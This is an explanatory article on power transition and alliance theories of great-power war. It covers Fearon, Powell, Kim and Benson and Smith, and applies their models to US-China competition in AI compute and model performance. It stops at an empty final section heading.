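# Alliance structure and war risk in technology races between rising and dominant powers

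## Why shifts in power can lead to war

The dominant power is the strongest state in the international system and the one that benefits most from its rules. A rising power is a state whose strength is growing faster than the dominant power's. Two large branches of research on war between great powers bear on their rivalry. One covers power transitions, the periods in which a rising power gains on the dominant power and may overtake it. The other covers alliances, including whether promises to fight for other states prevent wars or spread them. The dominant power rarely faces a rising power alone, since both have allies and less committed partners. Scholars disagree about what happens when those ties loosen, with some arguments implying that war between the leading powers becomes less likely and others that it becomes more likely.

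Technology can quickly shift power from one state to another. In a technology race, states try to develop or adopt a technology before their rivals do because they believe the lead will bring them power. Competition over artificial intelligence (AI) involves several such races at once. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, identifies five, including races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), to draw military power from AI and to spread AI through the economy.

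### Alliances, partnerships and compute

An alliance is a formal written commitment between states about what they will do in a war. *Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions* (Leeds, Ashley and colleagues, 2002), a dataset that now covers alliances signed from 1815 to 2018, distinguishes five promises a member may make: to give active military help if an ally is attacked, to help in other circumstances too, to stay out of an ally's conflicts, not to use force against the ally, or only to consult. An alliance that obliges its members to help a member under attack is a defence pact. The written form is central to a formal alliance (Poast and Dancy, 2026, *Alliance treaties*), but the wording often leaves governments considerable discretion.

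A partnership is declared cooperation without a binding promise to fight. China and Russia have had one since 1996. Their presidents meet regularly, and in 2022 the two governments declared that their partnership had "no limits". However, *Alliance Complements or Substitutes?* (Rosendorf, 2023) notes that the partnership contains no binding commitment to provide military support. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *US Allies vs. Partners*, commitments to partners are more ambiguous than commitments to allies and easier to change. A bloc is a leading power together with the states aligned with it through alliances or partnerships.

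Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A model learns patterns from very large amounts of data during training, then answers new requests during inference. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US commission on China wrote for Congress, describes training as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Once a model has millions of users, most compute goes into serving them, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU regards compute as a measurable bottleneck, with access to the best chips concentrated in a few countries and companies. Compute could therefore serve as a measure of a state's strength in AI, provided that rivals can count it.

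### War as a failed bargain

Wars are costly whoever wins. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two governments that know fighting will destroy part of what they are disputing do not settle beforehand and share what they save.

Fearon gives the example of a dispute over $100. War would cost each side $20 and give it an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting. More generally, let p be the probability that state A wins, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and its opponent B, as shares of the prize. A will accept any share above p − a, and B will accept any division that leaves A with less than p + b. The bargaining range lies between those two points, and its width is a + b, the combined cost of the war.

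A state's expectation of gain is therefore not enough to explain a war. Something must also stop the two sides from reaching a deal inside the range. The argument assumes that governments act as single rational agents, do not seek out risk, and can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. Fearon did not think real governments always fit this description, but he asked what could still prevent a deal if they did. He found private information and the commitment problem to be convincing answers. He was less persuaded by a third, that some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Powell (2006) later showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that these cases are commitment problems too.

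Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

### Private information

If both sides in the $100 dispute are sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. Disagreement about who would win can therefore be enough to close the bargaining range. If the governments are rational, the disagreement must come from private information, which one has and the other lacks. Fearon says this information can concern military capabilities, strategy and tactics, the population's willingness to endure a long war, and the intentions of third states.

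Ignorance alone is not enough to explain war, since governments can talk, but they also have reasons to mislead each other. A state that exaggerates its strength or resolve may get a better deal, and one that explains exactly how it would win may lose its advantage. In a simple game Fearon analyzed, state A makes a single demand without knowing how much war would cost B. A larger demand brings A more if B accepts but makes B more likely to fight, and A's best choice carries some risk of war whenever A's own costs are low enough. Letting B announce its costs first changes neither the demand (at least where A does not choose it at random) nor the overall risk, because B wants A to believe its costs are low whether or not they are.

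It is less clear how often this happens over capabilities, as opposed to resolve. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis inferred from an adversary's firmness that its forces must be stronger than they had thought, though leaders constantly revise their views of an adversary's willingness to fight. Powell raised another problem, which is that in the standard models of private information, a government that learned the truth would always rather make the necessary concession than fight. But Britain in 1939 moved towards war as it became more confident about what Hitler wanted, because it was not willing to satisfy him.

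### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when a state cannot make a binding promise not to use its future strength. Both sides may know everything relevant and still fail to make a deal, because one of them will have reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

The most relevant case is preventive war, in which a state starts a war now to stop an expected loss of relative power later. The rising power would gladly promise moderation, since it does not want to fight while it is weak, but once it is stronger, it can demand more and its rival will have to concede. Fearon pointed out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but control of Gulf oil would have given Iraq lasting leverage.

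Preemptive war, unlike preventive war, arises from an advantage in striking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If a state is more likely to win when it attacks than when it defends, each side needs a bigger share of the peacetime deal to keep it from attacking. When the gap between those two chances of winning exceeds the combined costs of war, no deal holds. A preemptive attacker worries about the next few days or weeks, while a preventive attacker worries about the coming years. Fearon thought preventive motives were more common and doubted that first-strike advantages cause many wars by themselves. More plausibly, they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other mistakes.

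Concessions can create the same problem when they strengthen the side that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more.

Powell found that one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power, lies behind all three situations. (A state that declines to strike first gives its opponent the chance to do so, which is also a shift.) In his account the danger depends on the size and speed of the shift, whereas the older theory of the political scientist A.F.K. Organski ties it to rough equality of strength. Writers on AI have taken up Powell's idea because of this focus on large, rapid shifts. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that if the United States or China believed the other was close to superintelligence,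 AI far beyond human ability, it might fear subjugation, and that great powers under such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply a framework of preventive-war risks to AGI development.

The First World War only partly supports the idea that shifts in power lead to war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power and ran serious risks because of it, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the motive to fight before Russia grew stronger made them more willing to gamble but did not cause the war on its own.

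### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how large a shift in power has to be to lead to war. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods and value all periods equally. The rising power would win a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.6 in every later period. War settles the division permanently and leaves each side worse off by 0.1 in every period.

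If the dominant power attacks now, it expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 per period, or 6.0 over ten periods. If it waits, the rising power can give it at most the whole current prize, worth 1. From the next period, the rising power could get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period by fighting, so it will accept no less. That leaves the dominant power at most 0.5 in each of the nine remaining periods, or 4.5 in total. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 to the dominant power, which is less than 6.0, so it attacks.

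Another deal would leave both powers better off. If the rising power took nothing now and only 0.4 in each later period, it would end with 3.6, compared with 2.0 from a war now, and the dominant power would end with 6.4. But the rising power cannot credibly promise to take only 0.4, because in the second period it could get 0.5 by force.

The dominant power's choice also depends on the number of periods. Compared with attacking, waiting leaves it 0.4 better off in the first period and 0.1 worse off in each later one. It therefore prefers to wait if there are fewer than five periods, is indifferent if there are exactly five, and attacks if there are more. The speed of the shift matters as well. If the rising power's chance of winning climbed by 0.1 a period and reached 0.6 only in the fourth, the rising power could hand over the whole prize three times before it became fully strong. Peace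 would then be worth up to 6.5 to the dominant power, which would no longer gain by attacking.

These figures are the most favorable to peace because they follow Powell's model, in which the declining power makes the offers. In Fearon's model, the rising power makes the demands and leaves the declining power only what it would get from a later war, which is 0.3 per period. Peace is then worth 3.7 to the declining power, and it does better by attacking with as few as three periods.

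Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the increase in what the rising power can secure by force is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has taken what it could get by fighting now. Here the rising power can secure 2.0 now and 4.5 in the next period, an increase of 2.5, while the surplus is only 10 − 2 − 6 = 2, so war follows. Powell gives a simpler rule for patient states with a long future. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the rising power's chance of winning grows by D, a preventive attack is worthwhile when D(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the shift must be more than 0.25. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough to make an attack worthwhile, which is a strong reason against full-scale war between nuclear powers. A limited strike would destroy less, so a smaller shift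 could be enough.

### How allies enter the calculation

Allies change each side's chance of winning a war. Whether this makes an attack more attractive depends on when their help would affect those chances. In the table, one ally changes the rising power's chance of winning by 0.1, and the other numbers from the example stay the same.

| Ally's help | Rising power's chance now | Rising power's chance later | War now, for the dominant power | Peace at best, for the dominant power | Attack? |
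|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ally | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.5 | Yes |
| To the dominant power, throughout | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | Yes |
| To the dominant power, now only | 0.2 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | Yes |
| To the dominant power, later only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 | No |
| To the rising power, now only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | No |
| To the rising power, later only | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 4.6 | Yes |

An ally that helps the dominant power equally in every period does not remove the motive for attack, because it raises the value of fighting now as well as the value of peace. The motive grows if the dominant power expects to lose an ally. It also grows if the rising power is expected to gain one, which is the reasoning behind attacks on alliances that are still forming. The table leaves out what an ally might ask for in return and whether it would actually help. It also leaves out the possibility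 that an alliance could commit the declining state to fighting later instead of giving way. Fearon observed that if the state could make such a commitment, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no need to attack now. A defence pact may be one way to do this.

Allies also change what each side believes about its chances in a war. Suppose that the dominant power counts on a partner's help and puts the rising power's chance of winning at 0.3, while the rising power has reason to think that the partner will stay out and puts it at 0.55. If war would cost each side 0.1 of the prize, the dominant power will not settle for less than 0.6 of it, nor the rising power for less than 0.45. These demands add up to 1.05, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. A public treaty might bring the two estimates closer together, while a vague partnership or a secret investment in a new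 technology makes it easier for them to diverge. The dominant power also has strong reason to overstate its confidence in its partner.

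## Equal strength between two blocs

Power transition theory holds that war between the leading powers is most likely when a dissatisfied rising power has become about as strong as the dominant power. A.F.K. Organski set out the theory in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, and he and Jacek Kugler developed it in *The War Ledger* (1980). Graham Allison later popularized a similar idea using a set of historical rivalries. The original theory gives allies very little weight. Woosang Kim later added them, and in Kim's version war can become more likely when the dominant power loses allies.

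### Parity and dissatisfaction

Organski described international politics as a pyramid, with the dominant power at the top, the other great powers below it and the smaller states at the bottom. In his account, a country's power comes mainly from internal sources, namely the size of its population, the productivity of its economy and the ability of its government to draw on both. Industrialization can multiply a country's power within a few decades. Since countries industrialize at different times, one great power can catch up with another without conquering territory or gaining an ally.

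In power transition theory, parity leads to war only if the challenger is also dissatisfied, usually because other states made the rules before it was strong enough to have a say. The United States overtook Britain without a war between them, which power transition theorists attribute to American satisfaction with the existing order. Their standard example of a dissatisfied challenger is Germany before 1914.

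Organski thought a large imbalance kept the peace because the stronger side could get what it wanted without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Near parity, the challenger has a real chance of winning. He expected the challenger to start the war, whereas in a preventive war the declining state attacks. His prediction is puzzling because a state growing faster than its rival would normally do better by waiting.

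Balance-of-power theorists, by contrast, expect equality to keep the peace because it restrains everyone. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, shows why both views are plausible. A state that grows weaker is more likely to accept any particular demand, but its stronger rival also demands more. Organski's argument relies on the first effect, and the balance-of-power argument relies on the second.

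Powell argues that the danger depends on how far the distribution of power differs from the distribution of benefits. Suppose that the dominant power holds 80 per cent of the disputed prize and has a 0.8 probability of winning a war, and that each side's losses from fighting would equal a tenth of the prize. The rising power already has 0.2 and could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from fighting, so it has no reason to attack. If its chance of winning grows to 0.5 while the division stays the same, it could expect 0.4 from fighting, twice what it has. If the two states had divided the prize equally to begin with, equal strength would have been the safest arrangement.

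In Powell's model, such a mismatch leads to war only if each state is also unsure how willing the other is to fight. Otherwise they would agree on a new division of benefits. The mismatch resembles Organski's dissatisfaction, but the danger in Powell's model does not peak at parity. It keeps growing if the rising power overtakes its rival and the division still has not changed.

When Powell wrote, statistical studies had not settled whether equality or preponderance was more peaceful. He lists one study that favored equality, several that favored preponderance, and one in which the pattern reversed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Others found no clear relation, and one found that war was least likely at both extremes. If Powell is right, this disagreement is not surprising, because a study that measures power but not the division of benefits could find almost any pattern,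 depending on its cases.

### Counting the allies

Kim (1989), in *Power, Alliance, and Major Wars, 1816-1975*, tested Organski's theory on the major wars of that period. War was more likely when two coalitions had roughly equal power, but not when two individual states did. This went against the balance-of-power view that equality prevents war, and against Organski's view that alliances matter little. Kim also found no support for Organski's claims that the overtaking itself and the challenger's rate of growth make war more likely.

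*Alliance Transitions and Great Power War* (1991) developed this result into a revised theory, in which a great power can catch up by growing or by gaining allies, and either can make the two sides dangerously equal. In *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, Kim (1992) applied the argument to the years 1648 to 1815, before most of the industrial growth on which Organski's theory depended. Kim similarly found that great-power war was most likely when the challenger, with its allies' support, caught up with the dominant power.

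Kim's measure of allied support starts from an index, devised by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, of how closely two states' alliances match. States with the same allies score high even if they have no treaty with each other. Kim then counts a third state's strength towards the side whose alliances more closely resemble its own. For the years after 1816, the index distinguishes defence pacts, promises of neutrality or nonaggression, agreements to consult, and no alliance at all. For the earlier period, Kim recorded only whether an alliance existed, so the data would not show a defence pact weakening into a promise to consult.

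Parity has a large estimated effect on the probability of war. In Kim's data for 1648 to 1815, the ratio of the weaker side's strength to the stronger side's ranges from about 0.15 to 1. Moving from the lowest ratio to the highest raises the calculated probability of war from 0.62 to 0.96. Neither figure is a realistic chance of war, because the calculation sets the other terms in the statistical model to zero. The change in the odds, which rise about fourteenfold, is more useful. If the probability of war were 1 per cent at the lowest ratio, it would be about 13 per cent at full equality.

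Even this figure is less certain than it looks, because Kim splits wars among many states into pairs, so a single large war supplies several cases. The years 1800 to 1815 alone contribute ten pairs, and some of the states in them were acting together. Kim therefore treats the statistical significance tests only as a rough guide to how strong the relationships are.

### When one ally changes sides

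Suppose a dominant power has a strength of 100 and allies with a combined strength of 80, while its challenger has a strength of 60 and allies with 20. The table shows how changes in some of these alliances affect the balance.

| Change | Dominant power's bloc | Challenger's bloc | Ratio of weaker to stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 80 | 0.44 |
| An ally worth 40 leaves the dominant power and stays neutral | 140 | 80 | 0.57 |
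| The same ally joins the challenger | 140 | 120 | 0.86 |
| All the dominant power's allies become neutral | 100 | 80 | 0.80 |
| All allies on both sides become neutral | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Only the challenger's allies become neutral | 180 | 60 | 0.33 |

An ally that changes sides affects the gap between the blocs twice as much as one that becomes neutral, because it weakens one bloc and strengthens the other. If an ally with a strength of 40 defects from the dominant power to the challenger, the ratio between the blocs passes 0.8, the usual threshold for parity. If allies became neutral instead, the dominant power would have to lose all of them for the ratio to reach 0.8. With both blocs intact, the challenger would need a strength of 124 to bring the blocs to parity, so it could overtake the dominant power while its bloc was still much weaker.

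In Kim's theory, loosening the dominant power's bloc raises the risk of war, and loosening the challenger's bloc lowers it. If both blocs dissolve, the risk rises in this example because the dominant power had more allied strength to lose. Kim's estimate for 1648 to 1815 implies that the odds of war would be three to four times as high if the ratio rose from 0.44 to 0.86. The estimate has no jump at 0.8, so even a rise to 0.57 would raise the odds. Risk would fall again if enough allies defected to make the challenger's bloc much stronger than the dominant power's.

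A balance-of-power theorist would read the same table the other way, with 0.86 as the safest arrangement and 0.33 as the most dangerous.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. States look for allies when they expect a war, and an ally may desert because it expects one. Equal blocs could therefore be associated with war partly because governments that foresaw a war had already built up the weaker side.

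Kim (2015), in *Rising China, pivotal middle power South Korea, and alliance transition theory*, argues that a pivotal middle power can add to the dominant power's strength, as the ally worth 40 does, and can also persuade the challenger to become more satisfied with the existing rules. Kim argues that South Korea could do both, as an American ally that also engages closely with China. The two roles may conflict, since a government may have to keep some distance from Washington before Beijing will listen to it, and that distance makes its support in a war less certain. Kim's theory predicts that parity and dissatisfaction both raise the risk of war, but Kim does not specify how large a drop in dissatisfaction would offset a given move toward parity.

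### Why a rising power might not wait

Kim and Morrow's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) addresses the puzzle in Organski's account with a model in which a rising state gains on a declining one from time −1 to time 1, with parity at time 0. War breaks out only if both sides are willing to fight. Each side suffers losses in a war, which fixes the division of the prize for the rest of the period. If the declining state gives in instead, it has to keep giving in, and at each later moment it receives only what a war at that moment would have brought it.

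*War and Power*, a set of university lecture notes, uses a version of the model in which the declining state's choice is easy to calculate. Let g be the rate at which the rising state gains strength, t the time and C the cost of war. If both states care only about their average expected gain, the declining state will resist as long as g(1 − t)²/12 is greater than C. The left-hand side is the loss it avoids by fixing the division now, before its position gets worse. This amount shrinks as the period runs out, so the declining state eventually prefers to concede.

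With g = 0.9 and C = 0.075, this turning point falls exactly at parity. Doubling the cost of war moves it back to −0.41, and halving the cost moves it forward to 0.29. The rising state can foresee that it will get concessions without a fight after the turning point, so it will go to war earlier only if it loses a lot by waiting.

The less the rising state has now, the more it loses by waiting. Suppose it holds a tenth of the prize. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.075, the rising state does better by waiting at every point before parity. If the reduction is half as large, fighting at time −0.5 is worth about 0.60 to it and waiting about 0.50. It therefore chooses to fight while it is still clearly the weaker side, because it has little to lose and waiting would prolong the existing division.

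Kim and Morrow found that war is more likely when its expected costs are low, when the rising state is dissatisfied and when it is willing to take risks. They also concluded that a cautious declining state tends to resist for longer, but this result depends on the formula that turns shares of the prize into satisfaction. *War and Power* shows that an equally reasonable formula can reverse it. The effects of cost and growth on the declining state's choice are the same under both formulas.

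The rate of growth made no clear difference to the probability of war in Kim and Morrow's statistical tests. Their model suggests that this is because faster growth gives the declining state more reason to fight now but also gives the rising state more reason to wait, and war occurs only if both are willing to fight. Powell's work on the commitment problem, by contrast, treats fast shifts in power as especially dangerous. The historical finding may also be a poor guide to very sudden changes, since no great power in the data gained strength nearly as fast as some writers expect with advanced AI.

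Kim and Morrow also object to the idea that a rising power's grievances build up until they cause a major war. They argue that a state should press its demands as soon as it expects to gain from them, and its rivals should grant them as power shifts, so few grievances should remain by parity. If many did remain and threatened a long and bloody war, fear of that war should deter both sides. They conclude that power shifts cause smaller wars, which become major ones when other great powers join in. The Second World War, for example, began as a war between Germany and Poland.

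In this account, a foreseeable shift should have the same effect on demands whether it takes the rising state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of its rival's strength, so parity has no special importance. But Kim and Morrow's statistical results showed that measures of national strength need to include support from allies. Declining states tend to look for allies, so the real transition may come some time after the rising state's own resources have passed its rival's, as in the example where the challenger needed a strength of 124.

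The objection about grievances depends on concessions keeping pace with power. That is plausible for trade terms, which governments can adjust gradually, but less so for borders, military bases or a permanent council seat, where a government must concede a lot or nothing. The declining state may also refuse a small concession because it fears the next demand, as Finland did in 1939. In either case, the rising state's benefits lag behind its power, and the mismatch Powell describes can grow.

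### Measuring power and dissatisfaction

All these tests need a number for each state's power. For the years after 1816, researchers usually use the index from the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars. It combines six indicators: the size of the armed forces, military spending, energy consumption, iron and steel production, total population and urban population. Because two of these measure population and two measure heavy industry, the index favors large countries with many factories, even if they are poor or technologically backward.

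Kim's index for 1648 to 1815 has only three indicators (army size, population and sea power) and no direct measure of the economy. Kim does not count Austria and Prussia as great powers because they lacked large navies and comparable data on their sea power were not readily available, although both fought in several of the largest wars of the period. The estimates of army size are rough, but Kim compared the index for France with a revised version and found a close match.

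Dissatisfaction is harder to measure, since governments rarely say publicly how much of the international order they want to replace. Kim counted a state as dissatisfied if its allies differed from the dominant power's. This measure makes the two parts of the theory hard to test separately, because a country's departure from the dominant power's bloc can both make it look dissatisfied and shift the balance of allied strength. A government may also sign a treaty with the challenger only because it fears a neighbor. Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, whose work both Powell and Kim discuss, found no relation between dissatisfaction and war. They suggested that major wars depend more on how much is at stake.

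Great-power wars are rare and most of those in the data are European, so historical research cannot supply many more cases. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used simulation instead. Three language models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games, some of them about a power transition. Payne reports strong support for power transition theory, including that the models argued in every power transition game that an opportunity might not come again. However, one model wrote that the scenario itself had stated this. The models had also very probably been trained on texts about power transitions, so they may have been repeating the theory. They also behaved differently from one another, with GPT-5.2 showing restraint in all three of its power transition games and losing each time.

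### The United States and China in AI

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (preprint, August 2026) argues that scholars should not treat AI as one more weapon or industry, because it could change all three sources of power in Organski's theory. These are population, the economy and political capacity. An aging country, for example, might use machines to replace missing workers. The argument is conceptual, and the preprint does not test it. It implies that a state's share of the world's AI matters mainly for what it adds to these older sources of power.

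In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reaches the compatible conclusion that the first state to build AGI would still have to apply it at a reasonable cost before gaining wealth, military strength or influence. This could sometimes prove unworkable.

The United States has far more AI compute than China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which tracks chips through customs and production data, about 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and about 18 per cent elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will have around 15 per cent of the world total, Europe 5 per cent and other countries outside the United States 11 per cent, which would leave the United States with 69 per cent. The table uses these shares to compare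 the strength of China's side with that of the American side.

| Period | China and US alone | All other countries with the US | All other countries with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied since 2022 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Forecast for 2031 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Even if every other country joined China and contributed all its compute, the ratio would remain far below 0.8. The gap has also been widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. These figures record where chips are rather than who uses them, and Chinese companies also rent compute abroad and obtain smuggled chips.

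How equal two blocs appear also depends on the unit of measurement. According to the same newsletter, China received about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, because many of its chips were weaker.

Adding up each bloc's compute understates the importance of some American partners. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of existing compute is less than a year old, so a country that can interrupt the supply of new chips soon matters more than one that owns many old ones. South Korea is in a similar position because its companies dominate the advanced memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than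 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. Without foreign memory, that figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028.

The two countries are much closer in model performance. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported scores from an index that combines many tests. The best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, a ratio of 0.72. The gap looked smaller in March on Arena, a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464, less than 3 per cent apart.

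Neither ratio is comparable to Organski's 0.8. Arena scores have no natural zero, and a 39-point lead implies that people will prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The lag in months is easier to interpret. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Chinese models were around six months behind until recently and predicts that new American restrictions will widen the gap. Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine months.

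Allies hardly affect this comparison, because the strongest models all come from the two leading powers. A bloc's model performance depends on its best model, so adding allies with weaker models does not raise it, although the leading power can share its best model with them.

*The Global Transition* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models the world economy to the end of the century. With the United Nations' 2017 population forecasts, China produces 25.6 per cent of world output in 2100 and the United States 11.2 per cent. With the 2024 forecasts, which project far fewer births in China, the shares are almost equal, at 14.9 and 14.4 per cent. If AI also speeds up automation dramatically, the United States leads by 25.3 to 16.9 per cent. The results are sensitive to the assumptions, and ending immigration would cut the American share from 14.4 to 9.2 per cent.

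Leaders act on their own estimates of the balance of power, and AI can be measured in many ways. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rival governments are likely to judge its effect on the balance differently. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds that many Americans see China as catching up or even winning, although Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If US officials believe that China is close to overtaking the United States, they may value allies and fear defections as if the two blocs were near parity, even with a compute ratio of 0.14.

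## When a new alliance invites attack

A state can gain an ally much faster than it can grow its economy. A rival that expects the alliance therefore has a motive for preventive war, yet states usually let hostile alliances form. In 1949 the US government learned that the Soviet Union would probably offer a treaty to China's new Communist government. The Truman administration decided against military action, and China and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in February 1950.

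Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, examined the wars of 1817 to 2007 and found little evidence of preventive strikes against an expected alliance. To explain why such strikes are rare, they built a model in which an alliance takes time to become useful. A year later, however, Benson described wars to deter alliance formation as "all too common" in a newspaper article.

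### The model

The model has three states. A protégé and a target bargain in every period over a prize worth 1. A defender shares the protégé's interest in the outcome and may offer it an alliance, but does not start wars. Until the alliance takes effect, each period has four steps:

1. The defender decides whether to offer an alliance, and the protégé decides whether to join. Both pay a cost for trying.
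2. If both agree, the alliance takes effect with probability r.
3. The protégé proposes a division of the prize for that period.
4. The target either accepts, and play moves to the next period, or goes to war, which settles the division permanently.

An alliance takes effect when it would help its members in a war, which may be long after they sign the treaty. The members may first have to make their weapons and command structures compatible, and domestic politics can delay the process. A French political scandal, for instance, held up the alliance between France and Russia in the 1890s. The probability r represents the speed of this process, to the extent that the allies can't control it.

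The target's payoff from war is w2 per period before the alliance takes effect and w2' afterwards, so w2 − w2' measures the size of the power shift. War before the alliance takes effect blocks it permanently. The discount factor d is the value of a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. If d is 0.9, the later gain is worth 90 per cent as much.

Once the alliance is in force, the target accepts a share of w2', because it could get no more by fighting. Before then, it could secure w2 permanently by going to war. The protégé must therefore offer it more than w2 for the time being, to make up for the lower share it will have to accept later. The smallest share that the target will accept while the alliance is pending is

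w2 + d × r × (w2 − w2') / (1 − d).

The second part of the formula is the compensation for the expected loss. It grows with the size of the shift and with its speed, since a faster alliance leaves less time in which to compensate the target. But the protégé cannot offer more than the whole prize. No peaceful deal is possible if the required share is greater than 1, which happens when

r > (1 − d)(1 − w2) / (d(w2 − w2')).

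Above this threshold, the target attacks at its first opportunity. The allies have already made one attempt by then, so war breaks out only if that attempt fails, which has probability 1 − r. At or below the threshold, the probability of war is zero. All this assumes that the alliance is cheap enough for the allies to want it. (Proposition 3 in the 2021 draft prints the peaceful and the warlike case in reverse. The draft's other propositions give the order used here, as do Benson and Smith (2022) in their summary of the published article.)

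### Why moderate speed is the most dangerous

If d is 0.9 and the alliance would lower the target's war payoff from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.2), or one-third. The last column of the table assumes that war before the alliance takes effect is worth 0.4 per period to the protégé, and it ignores the cost of building the alliance.

| Chance per period that the alliance takes effect (r) | Share the target needs in the meantime | Probability of war | Protégé's expected payoff |
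|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 1.12 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 1.48 | 40% | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.02 | 10% | 0.76 |

At r = 0.3, the protégé can keep the peace by giving up 94 per cent of the prize until the alliance takes effect. At 0.4, even giving up the whole prize is not enough, and war follows unless the first attempt succeeds. At 0.9, the target would be just as determined to attack but would probably be too late.

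The risk therefore jumps from zero to about two-thirds just above the threshold and falls steadily from there. Moderate speed is the most dangerous because the target expects the alliance to form too soon for concessions to make up for it, but still has a good chance of attacking before it forms.

The size of the shift also matters. If the alliance lowered the target's payoff from war only to 0.35, the threshold would be 1.33. No probability can exceed 1, so no speed would lead to war. A target that cares less about the future is also easier to buy off. With the original shift, the threshold rises to 0.75 if d is 0.8 and falls to 0.16 if d is 0.95.

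The finding that very fast alliances are fairly safe depends on the allies making their first attempt before the target can attack. If the target knew of the plan and could attack first, it would do so at any speed above the threshold, and war would be certain. A period in the model is best understood as the time the target needs to react, and r as the chance that the allies finish within that time. If the target learned to react twice as fast, an alliance with a 90 per cent chance of being ready in time would then have a 68 per cent chance, and the risk of war would rise from 10 to 32 per cent.

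### Slower and weaker alliances

Benson and Smith argue that allies often do better by holding back. In the example, a protégé that could slow the alliance to a speed of exactly one-third would expect a payoff of 0.67, more than at any speed between one-third and two-thirds. At r = 0.9, however, it would rather risk trying to finish first.

The allies could also weaken the alliance. At r = 0.4, reducing the power shift from 0.2 to 0.167 would remove the 60 per cent risk of war and raise the protégé's expected payoff from 0.56 to 0.67. In practice this might mean promising help in fewer situations, or stationing fewer troops on the protégé's territory.

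Benson and Smith cite NATO's Membership Action Plan, under which candidates must meet a series of requirements before joining, as an example of a deliberately slow process. Their later book, *The Window Before* (2025), also covers the opposite approach of concluding an alliance quickly or in secret. France and Russia negotiated for almost three years before concluding their 1894 alliance, but they kept it secret from Germany, its target.

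A gradual approach requires the protégé to make concessions and live without protection in the meantime. The same reasoning counts against loosening an existing alliance that its members may want to restore later, because they would have to go through the dangerous period again.

Allies may disagree about the pace. At r = 0.5, a member that values war at 0.4 would rather slow down, while one that values it at 0.55 would take the risk. Benson and Smith see this disagreement as a possible source of entrapment, in which an ally draws a state into a war it would not have chosen. The reluctant member joins the alliance anyway because it will probably take effect in time and would be valuable if it did.

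### Alliances that formed peacefully

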